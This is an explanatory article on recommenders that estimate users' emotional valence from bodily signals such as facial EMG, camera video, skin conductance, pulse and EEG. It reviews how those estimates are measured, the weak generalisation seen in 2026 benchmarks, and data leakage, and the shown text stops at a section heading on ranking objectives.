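# Recommendation systems that optimise for measured positive emotion, and the risks of that objective

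## What an emotion-aware recommender is, and what it replaces

A recommendation system, or recommender, is software that picks a few items, such as films, songs, news stories or products, for a particular person from a stock too large to look through. Most recommenders predict the person's behaviour, such as what she will choose, how highly she will rate it or how long she will watch, and rank items by those predictions. An emotion-aware recommender also takes account of how she feels. Some of these systems use that information only to make the usual predictions more accurate. Others estimate from bodily signals how pleasant her emotional state is, and rank items by how much they are expected to improve it.

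### From a stock of items to a ranked list

A recommender works in a cycle. It narrows the stock to a manageable set of candidates, a model scores each one, and the person sees a list of those with the highest scores. The system adds her response (playing, skipping, rating or ignoring an item) to its data, which changes the next round of scores. Designers build their aims into the score. An objective is the quantity a system is built to maximise, so a system that ranks by predicted star rating has high ratings as its objective. Changing what the score measures changes the list, and the rest of the system can stay the same.

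*Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes two basic ways to predict a rating. Content-based filtering uses descriptions of the items. For the internet radio service Pandora, trained analysts score each song on hundreds of musical characteristics, and the system finds songs whose characteristics match what the listener already likes. Collaborative filtering uses the responses of people with similar histories and needs no description of the item. The developers of Tapestry, the first recommender, coined the term "collaborative filtering".

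Keyword matching and collaborative filtering can recommend different films to the same person, as an invented example shows. Ana has liked two films, one with the keywords "space" and "robot", the other with "space" and "survival". The candidates for her next film are a space war film with robots and a courtroom drama about a family. A keyword matcher finds two shared words for the war film and none for the drama, so it recommends the war film. Now suppose that Ben and Chloe also liked Ana's two films, loved the drama, and gave up on the war film halfway. Collaborative filtering recommends the drama, without any record of what either film is about.

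Koren and colleagues judge collaborative filtering the more accurate method in general, but it has no data on a film that nobody has rated or a user who has rated nothing. This is called the "cold start" problem. A keyword matcher can recommend a new film on the day it appears.

### The formula behind a predicted rating

Matrix factorisation is a standard form of collaborative filtering, and its basic formula is short:

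r̂(u, i) = μ + b(u) + b(i) + q(i) · p(u)

Here r̂(u, i) is the rating that the model predicts user u will give item i. The overall mean, μ, is the average of all the ratings in the data. The user bias, b(u), is how far above or below that average this user tends to rate, and the item bias, b(i), is how far above or below it the item tends to be rated. The last term measures how well the user and the item match. The item vector q(i) and the user vector p(u) are lists of numbers of equal length, perhaps 20 to 100 entries each. Each position stands for a trait, or factor, on which items differ. The number in q(i) is how much of the trait the item has, and the number in p(u) is how much the user cares for it. Either number can be negative. The dot means multiplying the lists position by position and adding up the results.

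Koren and colleagues work through the first three terms for a user called Joe and the film *Titanic*. The average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and Joe is a critical rater who gives 0.3 less, so the three terms sum to 3.9. For the last term, suppose there were only two factors, romance and spectacle. *Titanic* scores 0.9 and 0.5 on them, and Joe, who dislikes romance but likes spectacle, scores −0.8 and 0.4. The products are −0.72 and 0.20, which sum to −0.52 and lower the prediction to about 3.4 stars.

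The training procedure learns these factors by searching for numbers that make the squared gap between predicted and known ratings small, with a penalty on large values so that the model does not memorise the few ratings it has. Some of the resulting factors look like "comedy versus drama", though others match nothing a person could name. *Latent Geometry of Taste* (2026) still uses the same mean and two biases on MovieLens 32M, a large public collection of film ratings, before it fits any vectors.

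The phrase "keyword-based collaborative filtering" combines two methods that use different evidence, so a system that fits it has to be a hybrid. One way to build such a system is to extend the formula. Koren and colleagues give each known attribute of a user, such as an age group, a vector and add it to p(u), and they note that items can be treated the same way. If the attributes are keywords, the system learns a vector for each one, such as "space" or "courtroom", from everybody's ratings. A film that nobody has rated starts with the vectors of its keywords, and the film's own vector corrects that first estimate as ratings come in.

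### What people say, do and feel

The formula includes the star rating Joe gave *Titanic*, which is only one kind of evidence, but nothing about how the film made him feel.

Stated preference is what a person says she wants, through ratings, surveys, settings or requests. This evidence is clear but scarce, because people rate only a tiny share of what is on offer. Revealed preference is what her behaviour seems to show she wants. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky build their model on purchases, viewing habits and browsing, with no direct input from the user. This evidence is plentiful but harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues point out that it contains little about dislike, since a viewer may have passed over a film because she hates the genre or because she has never heard of it. A single purchase may also have nothing to do with taste,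 so these systems usually put more confidence in repeated behaviour.

The new signal is measured affect, where affect means any felt emotional state, whether a brief emotion or a longer mood. A sensor records something that tends to vary with affect, such as palm sweat, heartbeat or facial movement, and a model converts the recording into a number. If the number represents how pleasant the state is, it is called a valence estimate. How closely the estimate matches the feeling depends on the sensor, the model and the person. Measured affect appeals to designers because it requires no action from the user and is available while the item is still playing.

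The three kinds of evidence can conflict for the same item. Masthoff and Gatt, in *In Pursuit of Satisfaction and the Prevention of Embarrassment*, describe a television viewer who is revolted by a news report but still satisfied to have seen it. She watches to the end and would rate it well, yet a sensor that worked perfectly would register distress. Ratings given afterwards also depend on memory, which can differ from what people felt at the time. Masthoff and Gatt cite an experiment in which doctors prolonged a colonoscopy with a short extra period of pain, and the patients who had been through more pain later reported less of it. People's later reports depended heavily on the worst moment and the end. A rating given after a film and a signal recorded throughout it therefore measure different things, and a designer has to decide which matters.

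### Valence and arousal

An emotion-aware recommender needs a scheme for describing feelings. Some schemes use labels, and the best known is the psychologist Paul Ekman's list of joy, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. The main alternative is the two-dimensional "circumplex" model, published by the psychologist James Russell in 1980. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) counts it among the most widely adopted models of its type. Its axes are valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a state feels, and arousal, which is how activated or calm it is. Joy is high on both axes, sadness is low on both, anger is unpleasant and activated, and contentment is pleasant and calm.

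Valence and arousal need separate axes because a signal can reflect one without the other. A sensor that measures only arousal gives much the same reading for a delighted listener and a furious one. Even with both axes, fear and anger sit close together, although they call for different responses. Some researchers add a third axis, dominance, which measures how much in control the person feels.

For a system meant to make people feel better, though, the map has an advantage over any list of labels, because software can try to maximise pleasantness along the valence axis, whereas nothing in Ekman's list ranks surprise above or below fear.

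### Emotion as input, emotion as target

A recommender can use an estimate of a person's feelings as an input, alongside the time of day and her viewing history, to help predict what she will like. The score is still a predicted rating or click. If the feeling is the target instead, the score is a prediction about the feeling itself. In the simplest form, it is the valence estimate the model expects after the item minus the current estimate.

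An invented listener is having a bad evening, with a valence estimate of −0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Her history shows that on such evenings she picks slow laments and rates them highly, but that her estimate tends to fall to −0.5 after a lament and rise to −0.1 after a certain cheerful song she seldom chooses. Using the same sensor and data, a system that treats her mood as an input recommends the lament first because she is sad, while a system that treats her mood as the target recommends the cheerful song first.

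Liu, Xu and colleagues argue in *A Music Recommendation System Based on Psychotherapy* that ordinary music recommenders can easily make matters worse for depressed listeners by offering them sorrowful music, so they based their own system on psychotherapy. The same objection applies to a system that detects a listener's depression and chooses music to match it.

When a system measures a feeling does not determine how it uses the measurement. *Affective recommender systems* (Tkalcic, Kosir and Tasic, 2011) introduced a common division of the user's session into entry, consumption and exit. A reading at entry usually serves as context, so it is an input. A smile at exit can also be an input, if the system treats it as a substitute for a five-star rating and continues to predict ratings. The smile becomes part of a target only when the system chooses items to make the user smile.

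Each kind of system also needs different evidence. If a system uses emotion as an input, the emotion data has to improve its predictions. Tkalcic, Burnik and colleagues report that emotive labels on items had raised the accuracy of recommenders. In a fashion study that Hasan and Bunescu summarise, Piazza and colleagues gathered 10,816 ratings of 64 products from 337 people, and found that knowing people's moods helped to predict their ratings, while their momentary emotions mostly added noise. Neither study shows whether a picture or a dress made anyone feel better, which a system that targets emotion would have to show.

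A recommender can take its target emotion from the user instead of a sensor. *A Text-Based Recommender System that Leverages Explicit Affective State Preferences* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) describes a system that lets the user write down the state she wants, which can be as specific as being pleasantly surprised by a conclusion, and then looks for items likely to induce it. The user chooses the target herself, whereas the designer chooses it for her in a system that maximises a valence estimate.

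### How the field sorts its own systems

Hasan and Bunescu's survey is the broadest review of this research, covering 207 articles. A search of titles, mostly from 2015 to 2025, found about 1,500 articles. Screening left 172, and following up their citations added 35 more. The survey sorts systems by the kind of state they model, following a typology by the psychologist Klaus Scherer. Attitudes are stable evaluations, such as liking or valuing something. Emotions are short, intense responses to something specific, and moods are longer and more diffuse. A further category covers hybrids, including systems that aim for serendipity, the pleasant surprise of finding something good without looking for it.

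The figure of 207 overstates how much of this work concerns feelings in the ordinary sense. Attitude-aware systems far outnumber the others, and they mostly mine written reviews for opinions. By this standard, a customer who praises a laptop's weight and complains about its battery has supplied an "affective" signal. Of the 51 emotion-aware recommenders in the survey's table, only five list physiological signals such as skin conductance, heart activity or brain waves among their data, and three more list video of users' faces. Most of the other data are ratings, reviews, tweets and item descriptions.

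The survey does not classify systems by whether they use emotion as an input or as a target, but its general account of how they work suggests that they use it as an input. The software models the user's affect, extracts emotional features from the items, and retrieves candidates by collaborative, content-based or hybrid filtering. It then re-ranks them to favour those that Hasan and Bunescu describe as aligned with the user's current state or long-term tendencies. One music system in the survey stores a listener's typing and mouse rhythm whenever she picks a track, and later offers the tracks she picked when her rhythm was similar. If she picked sad songs when she was sad, the system would offer them again when her rhythm matched.

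Of the systems the survey describes, only a 2023 music framework by Liu and colleagues is plainly meant to improve emotion. Its title includes the words "for emotion improvement", and its listed data are audio features, genre and listening history, with no bodily signal. A handful of others may or may not have this purpose. EmoWare, a video recommender, films its users' faces and learns by reinforcement, a method in which software repeats the choices that earn a reward. That method would suit a target system well, but the survey does not specify the reward. The serendipity systems are meant to produce a pleasant experience, but they infer it from other data. Hasan and Bunescu's own version calculates its score by multiplying the user's rating by a calculated shift in her preferences among topics, without checking whether she felt surprised.

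Of the 207 papers, one clearly treats emotion as a target and a few are doubtful cases. The clear case does not list data from the body among its inputs. This count is based on the survey's short descriptions, which may leave out some of the papers' aims. The survey's own examples mix the two roles. It suggests nostalgic films for a lonely user, which matches a mood, and amusing content for a sad one, which tries to change it, and presents both as adaptation to the user.

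### Origins

Systems that target a feeling are older than the survey's few examples suggest. The wider field dates from 1995, when Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Laboratory gave a name, in *Affective Computing*, to computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". The word "influences" already covers systems that target a feeling. The early argument was mostly about convenience. In *Affective Computing for HCI* (1999), Picard argued that machines could adapt to people more naturally if they could detect signs of frustration, confusion, dislike or interest.

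*A New Affect-Perceiving Interface and Its Application to Personalized Music Selection* (Healey, Picard and Dabek, 1998) describes a wearable computer that used emotion as both an input and a target. The device was designed to learn a listener's preferences from her body as well as from what she said she liked, and its music program, *The Affective DJ*, was also designed to change how she felt. A sensor on her palm measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal. At the end of each song, the program averaged the last 30 seconds of readings and recorded the change from the end of the previous song. After a session of random songs, it used these records to assemble an "energizing" list, meant to raise her skin conductance by one microsiemens, and a "relaxing" list, meant to lower it by the same amount.

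The informal trial had four participants, who each took part for about an hour and a half. One produced no usable signal because the sensor was plugged into the wrong channel. The relaxing list lowered skin conductance every time. The energizing list did not always raise it, perhaps because the program had so few songs that it kept repeating the best one, which two listeners found annoying. Annoyance is also an activated state, and the Affective DJ targeted arousal rather than pleasantness, so nothing in its objective penalised annoying the listener.

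*The Affective Remixer* (Chung and Vercoe, 2006), from the same laboratory, describes a system that works with segments of music instead of whole songs. One model infers the listener's current state, and another selects and rearranges segments to change that state.

In the same year, Masthoff and Gatt started from recommendation. They wanted to choose sequences of items, such as news stories or music clips, for a group watching together. Each member will sometimes have to sit through an item she dislikes, and the system should keep her from becoming too unhappy during the sequence. They therefore treated satisfaction as an affective state that changes with every item. In their simplest model, satisfaction after a new item equals the previous satisfaction multiplied by a decay factor δ, between 0 and 1, plus the impact of the new item. They calculate the impact by taking the viewer's rating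 on a ten-point scale, adjusting it for how generously she rates overall, subtracting the midpoint of 5.5 and squaring the result, keeping the minus sign for items she dislikes.

The order of the items then matters. Without the adjustment for generosity, an item rated 9 has an impact of 12.25 and an item rated 4 has an impact of −2.25. If δ is 0.8, the viewer's mood ends at 7.55 when the higher-rated item comes first and at 10.45 when it comes last. A further version adjusts the next item for the viewer's mood so far, because people in a good mood judge what follows more kindly.

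Masthoff and Gatt compared the models with the judgements of people who saw the ratings of three imaginary viewers and guessed how satisfied each would be. Values of δ of 0.8 or higher fitted best, so the guesses implied that satisfaction fades slowly. This is only indirect evidence about satisfaction, because it comes from people imagining how others would feel. Masthoff and Gatt treated the ratings as accurate and used no sensors. They thought such modelling was unnecessary for a person watching alone, since a system need only show the item with the highest rating. That holds as long as the item she rates highest also leaves her feeling best, which would not be true of the depressed listener Liu and colleagues describe.

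## How pleasure and displeasure are estimated from the body

Sensors can only measure valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) indirectly, from readings of sweat, blood flow, muscle activity or voltages on the scalp. Each processing step that turns these readings into an estimate rests on assumptions that may not hold for a particular person at a particular time.

### From the sensor to the number

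In *Decoding Emotional Valence from Wearables*, Grzeszczyk, Lisowska and colleagues (2023) used an ordinary smartwatch to estimate whether people felt pleasure or displeasure. Fifteen volunteers wore one for two weeks and answered short questionnaires about their emotions. While they answered, the watch took readings by photoplethysmography (PPG), which shines green light into the wrist and measures how much comes back. That amount varies as each heartbeat pushes blood through the vessels.

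The next step removes artefacts, which are changes in the signal not caused by the heartbeat, such as those from the watch slipping on the wrist. Grzeszczyk and colleagues took the 30 seconds on either side of each answer and applied a filter that discards changes too slow or too fast to be a pulse. The filter can't remove movements that repeat at a rate typical of a pulse, such as an arm swinging 90 times a minute. Of the 482 questionnaires, only 216 had usable heartbeat data, partly because some volunteers answered on their phones and partly because of poor signals.

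The model receives summary numbers, called features, in place of the raw recording. Here they included heart rate and several measures of heart rate variability, which is how much the time between beats changes. One common measure is the square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals. For intervals of 800, 850 and 810 milliseconds, the differences are 50 and −40, so the measure is about 45 milliseconds.

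People differ so much at rest that a raw feature means little without a personal baseline. A pulse of 72 is high for someone who averages 60 and slightly low for someone who averages 75. Some designers therefore subtract the person's average, and often divide by their usual spread. Others subtract a reading from just before the item began. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* (Shepelenko, Kosonogov and Shestakova, 2026) tested the second method with software that scores valence from video of the face. Subtracting the score from the second before each picture raised the correlation between the software's scores and people's own ratings from 0.71 to 0.87. The choice of baseline also changes what the number means. If a listener has been miserable for an hour, a baseline taken just before the latest song already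 includes that misery, so the corrected score shows only whether the song made a difference.

The model then learns to predict labels, which usually come from self-report. Grzeszczyk and colleagues added up each volunteer's scores for feeling active, inspired, attentive, determined and alert. They labelled totals of 17 or more "high" and totals of 14 or less "low", and dropped the ones in between. All five words describe activated states, so a person who felt calm and content could get a low score. The trained model distinguished high from low in 65 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

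A simple way to turn such a model's output into a valence estimate is to take the probability p that the state is pleasant and compute 2p − 1, so that a probability of 0.3 becomes −0.4. The result measures how confident the model is that the state is pleasant or unpleasant, not how strong the feeling is. If the model is almost certain that a mildly pleasant state is pleasant, the estimate will be close to 1. A model that predicts the rating itself avoids this problem but needs finer labels.

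### Muscles that frown and smile

Bodily signals differ greatly in how closely they relate to pleasantness, and the activity of two facial muscles is the most closely related. The corrugator draws the eyebrows together in a frown, and the zygomaticus lifts the corners of the mouth in a smile. Electromyography (EMG) uses electrodes on the skin to measure the small voltages that muscle fibres produce when they contract, and it can detect contractions too weak to see.

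In *Read My Face*, Höfling, Gerdes and colleagues (2020) showed 60 pictures to 43 people and subtracted the activity of the corrugator, which draws the brows into a frown, from that of the zygomaticus, which pulls the mouth into a smile. The result correlated at 0.78 with how pleasant people found the pictures, and it separated pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures within the first second.

Other things also move these muscles. People frown at bright light or when they concentrate, smile out of politeness, talk and chew. Smiling muscles can also respond to unpleasant material. *Facial EMG sensing for monitoring affect using a wearable device* (Gjoreski, Kiprijanovska and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 38 people watched 25 videos in a virtual reality headset with built-in EMG sensors. Zygomaticus activity was lowest for neutral videos, higher for negative ones and highest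 for positive ones. A system that took this muscle alone as a sign of pleasure would score negative videos above neutral ones. Corrugator activity distinguished positive from negative videos, but did not distinguish neutral videos from either. The research team included staff of Emteq, which makes the sensor.

### Video of the face

A camera is more practical for a phone or television because it needs no electrodes. FaceReader, the commercial program used in both picture studies, fits a mesh of about 500 points to the face and estimates the activity of 20 "action units", which are visible movements such as lowering the brow. It uses these estimates to score basic emotions such as happiness and anger, then calculates valence by subtracting the unpleasant scores from the pleasant one.

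Such programs work best on posed expressions, which make up most of their training data. Shepelenko and colleagues note that an earlier version of FaceReader correctly classified 88 percent of the expressions in two standard collections. Spontaneous expressions are weaker, and software often scores them as neutral. In the experiment by Höfling and colleagues, the camera's valence score correlated with people's ratings at 0.63 across all 60 pictures, but at only −0.07 within the unpleasant ones, where the correlation for EMG was 0.58. The camera's score also lagged about two seconds behind the picture, so a reaction to a fast-moving video could be matched to the wrong moment.

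Lighting, head angle, glasses, beards and a hand on the chin can all interfere with the camera. In the study by Shepelenko and colleagues, one group wore facial electrodes held on with skin-coloured tape, and the other had bare faces. The camera's valence score correlated with participants' ratings at 0.46 in the first group and 0.87 in the second, although both groups rated the pictures alike. Most of these pictures were unpleasant, so the camera can do better on displeasure than the older experiment implies. Everyone in that experiment wore electrodes, although Höfling and colleagues argue that the electrodes did not cover the parts of the face that mattered.

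### Skin conductance

A skin conductance sensor, also called an electrodermal sensor, passes a tiny current between two points on the palm, fingers or wrist. Sweat conducts electricity, so the reading rises as the sweat glands become active. The sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, controls those glands. It responds to both threats and thrills, so the signal tracks arousal much better than valence.

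Höfling and colleagues' data fit this account, since skin conductance rose for both pleasant and unpleasant pictures. It had a correlation of 0.40 with rated arousal and −0.13 with rated valence, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. The signal is also slow, as the pictures made a difference only from the fourth second. Heat, exercise, a deep breath, dry skin or a loose electrode can change it too.

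### Heart rate and its variability

Heart rate has a similar weakness as a measure of pleasure. Sympathetic nerves speed the heart up and the vagus nerve slows it down, and the balance between them depends mostly on what the body has to do. Standing up, climbing stairs, coffee, illness and fitness all affect this balance, and slow breathing alone can raise heart rate variability.

Excitement and fear both make the heart beat faster. Grzeszczyk and colleagues found that the volunteers' heart rates rose slightly when they reported more positive affect, and also when they reported being afraid. The researchers point out that their positive words described activated states, so the first result may reflect arousal rather than pleasure. A relaxed and happy person might well have a slower pulse than usual.

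Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski (2026) warn in *Take it Personally* that optical pulse sensors can perform differently on darker skin, which absorbs more light. They excluded people with a body mass index of 30 or more because the signal deteriorates in that group. A recommender that relied on these sensors would serve some users worse than others.

### Skin temperature and voice

Skin temperature depends largely on how much warm blood flows near the surface. Under stress, sympathetic nerves narrow the small vessels in the hands, and the fingers cool. A draught, a cold drink or a tight strap also cools them. The signal changes over tens of seconds, so it is better suited to measuring a response to a whole song than to a scene in a film.

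Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *The audio-visual integration effect on music emotion*, put a temperature sensor on the back of listeners' necks and summarised the readings from one minute of each two-minute piece of music. Listeners rated the happy pieces 6.43 for valence on average and the sad ones 2.80, but the arousal ratings were almost equal, at 6.83 and 6.80. Every study of valence needs to match arousal in this way, because otherwise a model can separate pleasant from unpleasant items by arousal alone and appear to have detected valence.

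A microphone records the pitch, loudness, speed and tone of speech, which change with breathing and tension in the throat muscles. These features also mainly reflect arousal, since people raise their voices in both joy and anger. Höfling and colleagues list speech analysis among possible ways to measure arousal without contact. Language, accent, a cold, background noise and the presence of other people all affect the recording. Voice is also less useful in a recommender because people mostly keep quiet while listening to music or watching a film.

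### Frontal asymmetry in the EEG

Electroencephalography, or EEG, measures voltages on the scalp that large groups of brain cells produce together. Researchers who want to estimate valence often look at alpha waves, which repeat about 8 to 13 times a second. More alpha usually means less activity in the brain tissue below. Frontal alpha asymmetry compares the two sides of the forehead:

asymmetry = ln(alpha power on the right) − ln(alpha power on the left)

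Here ln is the natural logarithm. If alpha power is 12 units on the right and 10 on the left, the asymmetry is about 0.18. A positive number means more alpha on the right, and so relatively more activity on the left.

One long-standing theory links relatively greater activity on the left side of the brain to pleasant emotion, and on the right side to unpleasant emotion. Another, which *Issues in localization of brain function* traces to the psychologist Richard Davidson, links the left side to approach, the urge to move towards something, and the right side to withdrawal. The two theories usually make the same prediction, because people tend to approach what they enjoy and avoid what they dislike. They differ on anger, which is unpleasant but often makes people want to confront its cause. *Is love right?* describes research that ties anger to relatively greater left activity. If the approach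 theory is right, a decoder based on this asymmetry could score a viewer's fury at a political video as pleasure.

The measure may also reflect a person's lasting traits more than their current feelings. Researchers commonly record it at rest and treat it as a stable trait, and *An asymmetric inhibition model of hemispheric differences in emotional processing* reports that it does not in general correlate with current mood. *Asymmetric hemisphere activation in tenderness* notes that the direction of its link with emotion varies between studies. Blinks and forehead tension also add electrical noise where the electrodes sit.

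### How a test can inflate a score

The accuracy reported for any of these signals depends heavily on how the researchers split their data into training and test sets. Suppose a viewer watches a ten-minute comedy, which she rates 8 out of 9, and then a ten-minute film about an accident, which she rates 2. A researcher cuts the recording of her skin conductance into 120 ten-second windows and puts a random fifth of them in the test set. Skin conductance drifts slowly during the session, so almost every test window has a neighbour in the training set with nearly the same reading and the same label. A model that copies the label of the most similar training window will be right almost every time. But it would be useless the next day, because it relies on similar readings coming from the same half of this session.

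Data leakage occurs when information about the test answers gets into the training data. It can happen even when neighbouring windows of a recording are not split between the training and test sets. If one volunteer has a resting pulse of 52 and is nearly always cheerful, while another has a resting pulse of 80 and is usually gloomy, a model can identify each of them by pulse and predict their usual mood. It will then score well on those two people but fail on a third.

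The standard remedy is to train the model on all participants but one, test it on that person, and repeat this for each participant. The result estimates how well the system would work for a new user. Prediction is easier when a recommender has already collected a user's ratings for weeks, and training on that user's earlier data is then legitimate, as long as the test data come from later days. Grzeszczyk and colleagues trained on the first two-thirds of each volunteer's answers and tested on the rest, so their 65 percent applies to people whose earlier answers were in the training data.

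### What the 2026 tests found

The broadest comparison is *FEEL*, an April 2026 benchmark by Singh, Gupta and colleagues that covers 19 public datasets of skin conductance and pulse recordings. They sorted every recording into high or low valence and high or low arousal, and tried 16 kinds of model, always testing on people absent from the training data. Their main score, F1, combines the share of recordings labelled pleasant that really were pleasant with the share of pleasant recordings that the model found. It runs from 0 to 1, and random guessing gives about 0.5 when the two classes are equally common.

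Across the 19 datasets, the best valence score ranged from 0.40 for a dataset on public speaking to 0.98 for WESAD, a laboratory dataset on stress and amusement, with a median of 0.71. Four datasets from everyday life or work scored 0.41, 0.47, 0.62 and 0.94, so recording outside the laboratory does not explain the differences. Each figure is the best of many models and signal combinations, so a designer who had to choose one in advance should expect a lower score.

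The median for arousal was 0.70, almost the same as for valence, and skin conductance alone gave the best valence score in 13 of the datasets. The skin conductance result is surprising because that signal follows arousal. The labels probably explain part of it. In eight datasets they come from the task rather than the participants, so a stressful speech counts as unpleasant for everyone. A model can then predict the valence label correctly by detecting stress.

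Singh and colleagues also trained models on one group of datasets and tested them on another. The best model trained on real-life data scored 0.79 on laboratory data, but the best score on a real-life dataset left out of training was only 0.49. The comparison is uneven because the first figure was chosen from a larger set of models. The results by type of label are more useful for a recommender. Models trained on labels from the task scored at most 0.63 on people's own reports, so learning which situations are supposed to be unpleasant did not enable them to predict well how individuals said they felt.

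The August 2026 study by Kunc and colleagues is closer to the conditions in which a recommender would work. People wore smartwatches in daily life for four weeks and occasionally reported whether they had just felt an intense emotion. The question covered only intensity, which should be easier to detect with a pulse sensor than valence. The researchers first trained a model on more than two million unlabelled ten-second recordings from 22 people to learn the general structure of the signal. They then tested it on 24 other people, who had supplied 3,066 answers.

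For people the model had not seen, F1 was between 0.45 and 0.48, while random guessing scored 0.46. The same pretrained model scored 0.88 at distinguishing moving from being still, so the recordings did contain information, but most of it was about the body's movements. When Kunc and colleagues trained the model only on data from a person's earlier days and tested it on later ones, the score rose to 0.54, against 0.49 for guessing. The improvement was statistically reliable, but the model would still misjudge a user very often.

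Other results from the same year look far better. *From Stress to Affect* (Hagos, Aryal and Burge, 2026) reports 99.02 percent accuracy at telling rest, stress and amusement apart in WESAD, and 89.96 percent at telling high from low valence in EmoWear, a dataset in which 48 people watched film clips. Hagos and colleagues left one person out at a time and kept the people in the training, validation and test sets separate. As described, this method rules out leakage between the sets, even though successive windows in EmoWear overlapped by 80 percent.

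A model tested on people left out of its training can still rely on cues other than their feelings. Everyone in WESAD went through the same procedure, and the model received motion-sensor data. Hagos and colleagues acknowledge that it may have detected posture or activity typical of each part of the experiment. Their 99 percent result therefore shows that the model can recognise the stages of that experiment in a new participant, but not that it can recognise feelings.

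Hagos and colleagues report a spread of ±0.36 percentage points for the EmoWear figure, calculated over all the held-out people and repeated runs. If so, the model was almost equally accurate for all 48 viewers, which is hard to believe when the signal differs so much between people. The spread more likely describes how much the average changed between runs. The paper also reports two different scores on WESAD for the same type of network with the same wrist sensors, 91.06 percent in one table and 98.20 percent in another, each with a stated spread below half a percentage point.

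On EmoWear valence, logistic regression scored 53 percent, barely better than chance, while a random forest given much the same summary statistics scored 80 percent. The data may contain complicated patterns that only the forest can use. Leaked windows would produce the same gap, because a random forest, unlike logistic regression, can memorise neighbouring windows. An independent rerun of the split would show which explanation is right. Singh and colleagues' best valence score on EmoWear was 0.78, but they used fewer sensors, so the two results are not directly comparable.

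### What a correlation of −0.87 means for one viewer

Shepelenko and colleagues showed people 32 pictures of dogs, some of them injured or homeless, and measured activity in the corrugator, a muscle used in frowning. They averaged the participants' muscle activity and self-reported valence for each picture, and found a correlation of −0.87 between the two sets of averages. Pictures that made people frown more on average therefore tended to be rated more unpleasant on average, but this does not show how accurately a sensor could infer one person's feelings from her frown.

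In the same study, the first group's average muscle activity also had a correlation of −0.91 with the average ratings of the second group, who were different people. One person's frown cannot reveal a stranger's private reaction, but both averages reflect what the pictures are like, because averaging removes most of what is particular to each viewer.

A hypothetical example shows how much more accurate averaged readings can be than single ones. Suppose pictures differ in their typical effect on the corrugator with a standard deviation of 1, and a single reading also varies with the person and the moment, with a standard deviation of 4. Averaging across 40 people reduces the second figure to about 0.63 (4 divided by the square root of 40). The averaged reading then has a correlation of about 0.85 with the picture's typical effect, compared with 0.24 for a single reading. If the values follow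 a bell curve, averaged readings place about 82 percent of pictures on the correct side of the middle, compared with about 58 percent for single readings.

These percentages are only illustrative, because the true size of the individual variation is unknown here. Höfling and colleagues' correlations are also based on averages for each picture, so the same caution applies. Such figures can help show which of two trailers audiences find more unpleasant, but a recommender has to choose for one person, usually from a single viewing.

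### Do emotions have bodily signatures?

An older dispute about what emotions are underlies the disappointing scores. Singh and colleagues describe bodily signals as a direct and involuntary window into emotional states. Many researchers have made a stronger assumption, that each emotion, such as fear or anger, has its own identifiable pattern of bodily activity. Hoemann, Khan and colleagues (2020) call this the "fingerprints hypothesis" in *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*. On this view, differences between instances of fear come from noise, social rules or weak laboratory methods, and better sensors should eventually make it possible to identify the emotion despite them.

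The opposing view is that bodily differences between instances of the same emotion are part of what emotions are. On this view, fear of a spider and fear of an exam prepare the body for different things, so there is no reason to expect fear to have a single pattern. Siegel and colleagues tested this in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (2018) by pooling 202 laboratory studies of heart activity, sweating and similar responses. Emotions often changed these measures, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Barrett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the face in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). People scowl more often than chance when angry, but they are often angry without scowling, and they also scowl when they are not angry.

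*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios for 13 kinds of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable facial patterns.

Many classifiers can tell emotions apart, and defenders of fingerprints can cite them as evidence. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* describes how researchers usually build these classifiers. They list emotions, choose films or music that evoke typical cases and keep the emotions as distinct as possible, then train a model to separate the results. If the model succeeds, those particular cases differ, but the same pattern may not appear when someone is angry at a referee or frightened by a phone call.

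A system that only estimates valence does not have to tell anger from fear or sadness, as long as it places all three on the unpleasant side. A signal that cannot identify specific emotions can still be useful for this. In the dog picture study, average corrugator activity rose with reported sadness, fear, anger and disgust, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.90, and fell with happiness. When electrodes covered part of the face, the camera's sadness and anger scores stopped predicting how much people would donate to help the dogs, but its valence score still did.

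Pleasure and displeasure are easier to estimate from the face than from the rest of the body. Sweating and heart rate do not divide neatly into pleasant and unpleasant patterns, or into patterns for fear and anger. Even from the face, a valence estimator still has to distinguish displeasure from concentration, and enjoyment from the cheek movements that accompany an upsetting video.

### Why self-report is still the reference

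Where the aim is to measure feeling, these tests usually compare the sensor with what people say, even though sensors appeal partly because they avoid the faults of self-report. Ratings given afterwards depend on memory, as the colonoscopy patients showed, and people use scales differently. Kunc and colleagues give the example of someone who gives the highest possible rating to finding five dollars in the street, and later gives the same rating to winning the lottery. Asking a question can also change the answer, and Shepelenko and colleagues say this may have affected their own ratings.

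Self-report remains the reference because valence is defined as how pleasant a state feels, and only the person feeling it has direct access to it. The alternatives all depend on self-reports at some point. Researchers treat corrugator muscle activity as a sign of displeasure because it accompanied unpleasant ratings in earlier studies. Labels based on the task assume that everybody enjoys a comedy, for example, and expert observers have to infer feelings from outward signs, much as the software does.

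When a sensor and a report disagree, no third instrument can show which is right. A low score may mean that the model, the rating or both are wrong, and errors in the ratings limit how good any model can appear. Researchers can reduce those errors by asking soon after the event, asking more than once and comparing each person's ratings mainly with that person's other ratings. They cannot replace the reports with the sensor, because they would then have no evidence that the sensor was still measuring the right thing. Likewise, if designers stop asking users how they feel after a recommender launches, they cannot tell whether its estimates have drifted.

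## How a valence estimate becomes the target of a ranking system

A valence estimate describes how pleasant a person's state is at one moment. To rank items by their effect on her, a system also has to predict how she will feel after items she has not yet played. Its designer has to decide which predicted feelings count as a good result, and that decision changes which songs rank highest.

### Four objectives and one sad listener

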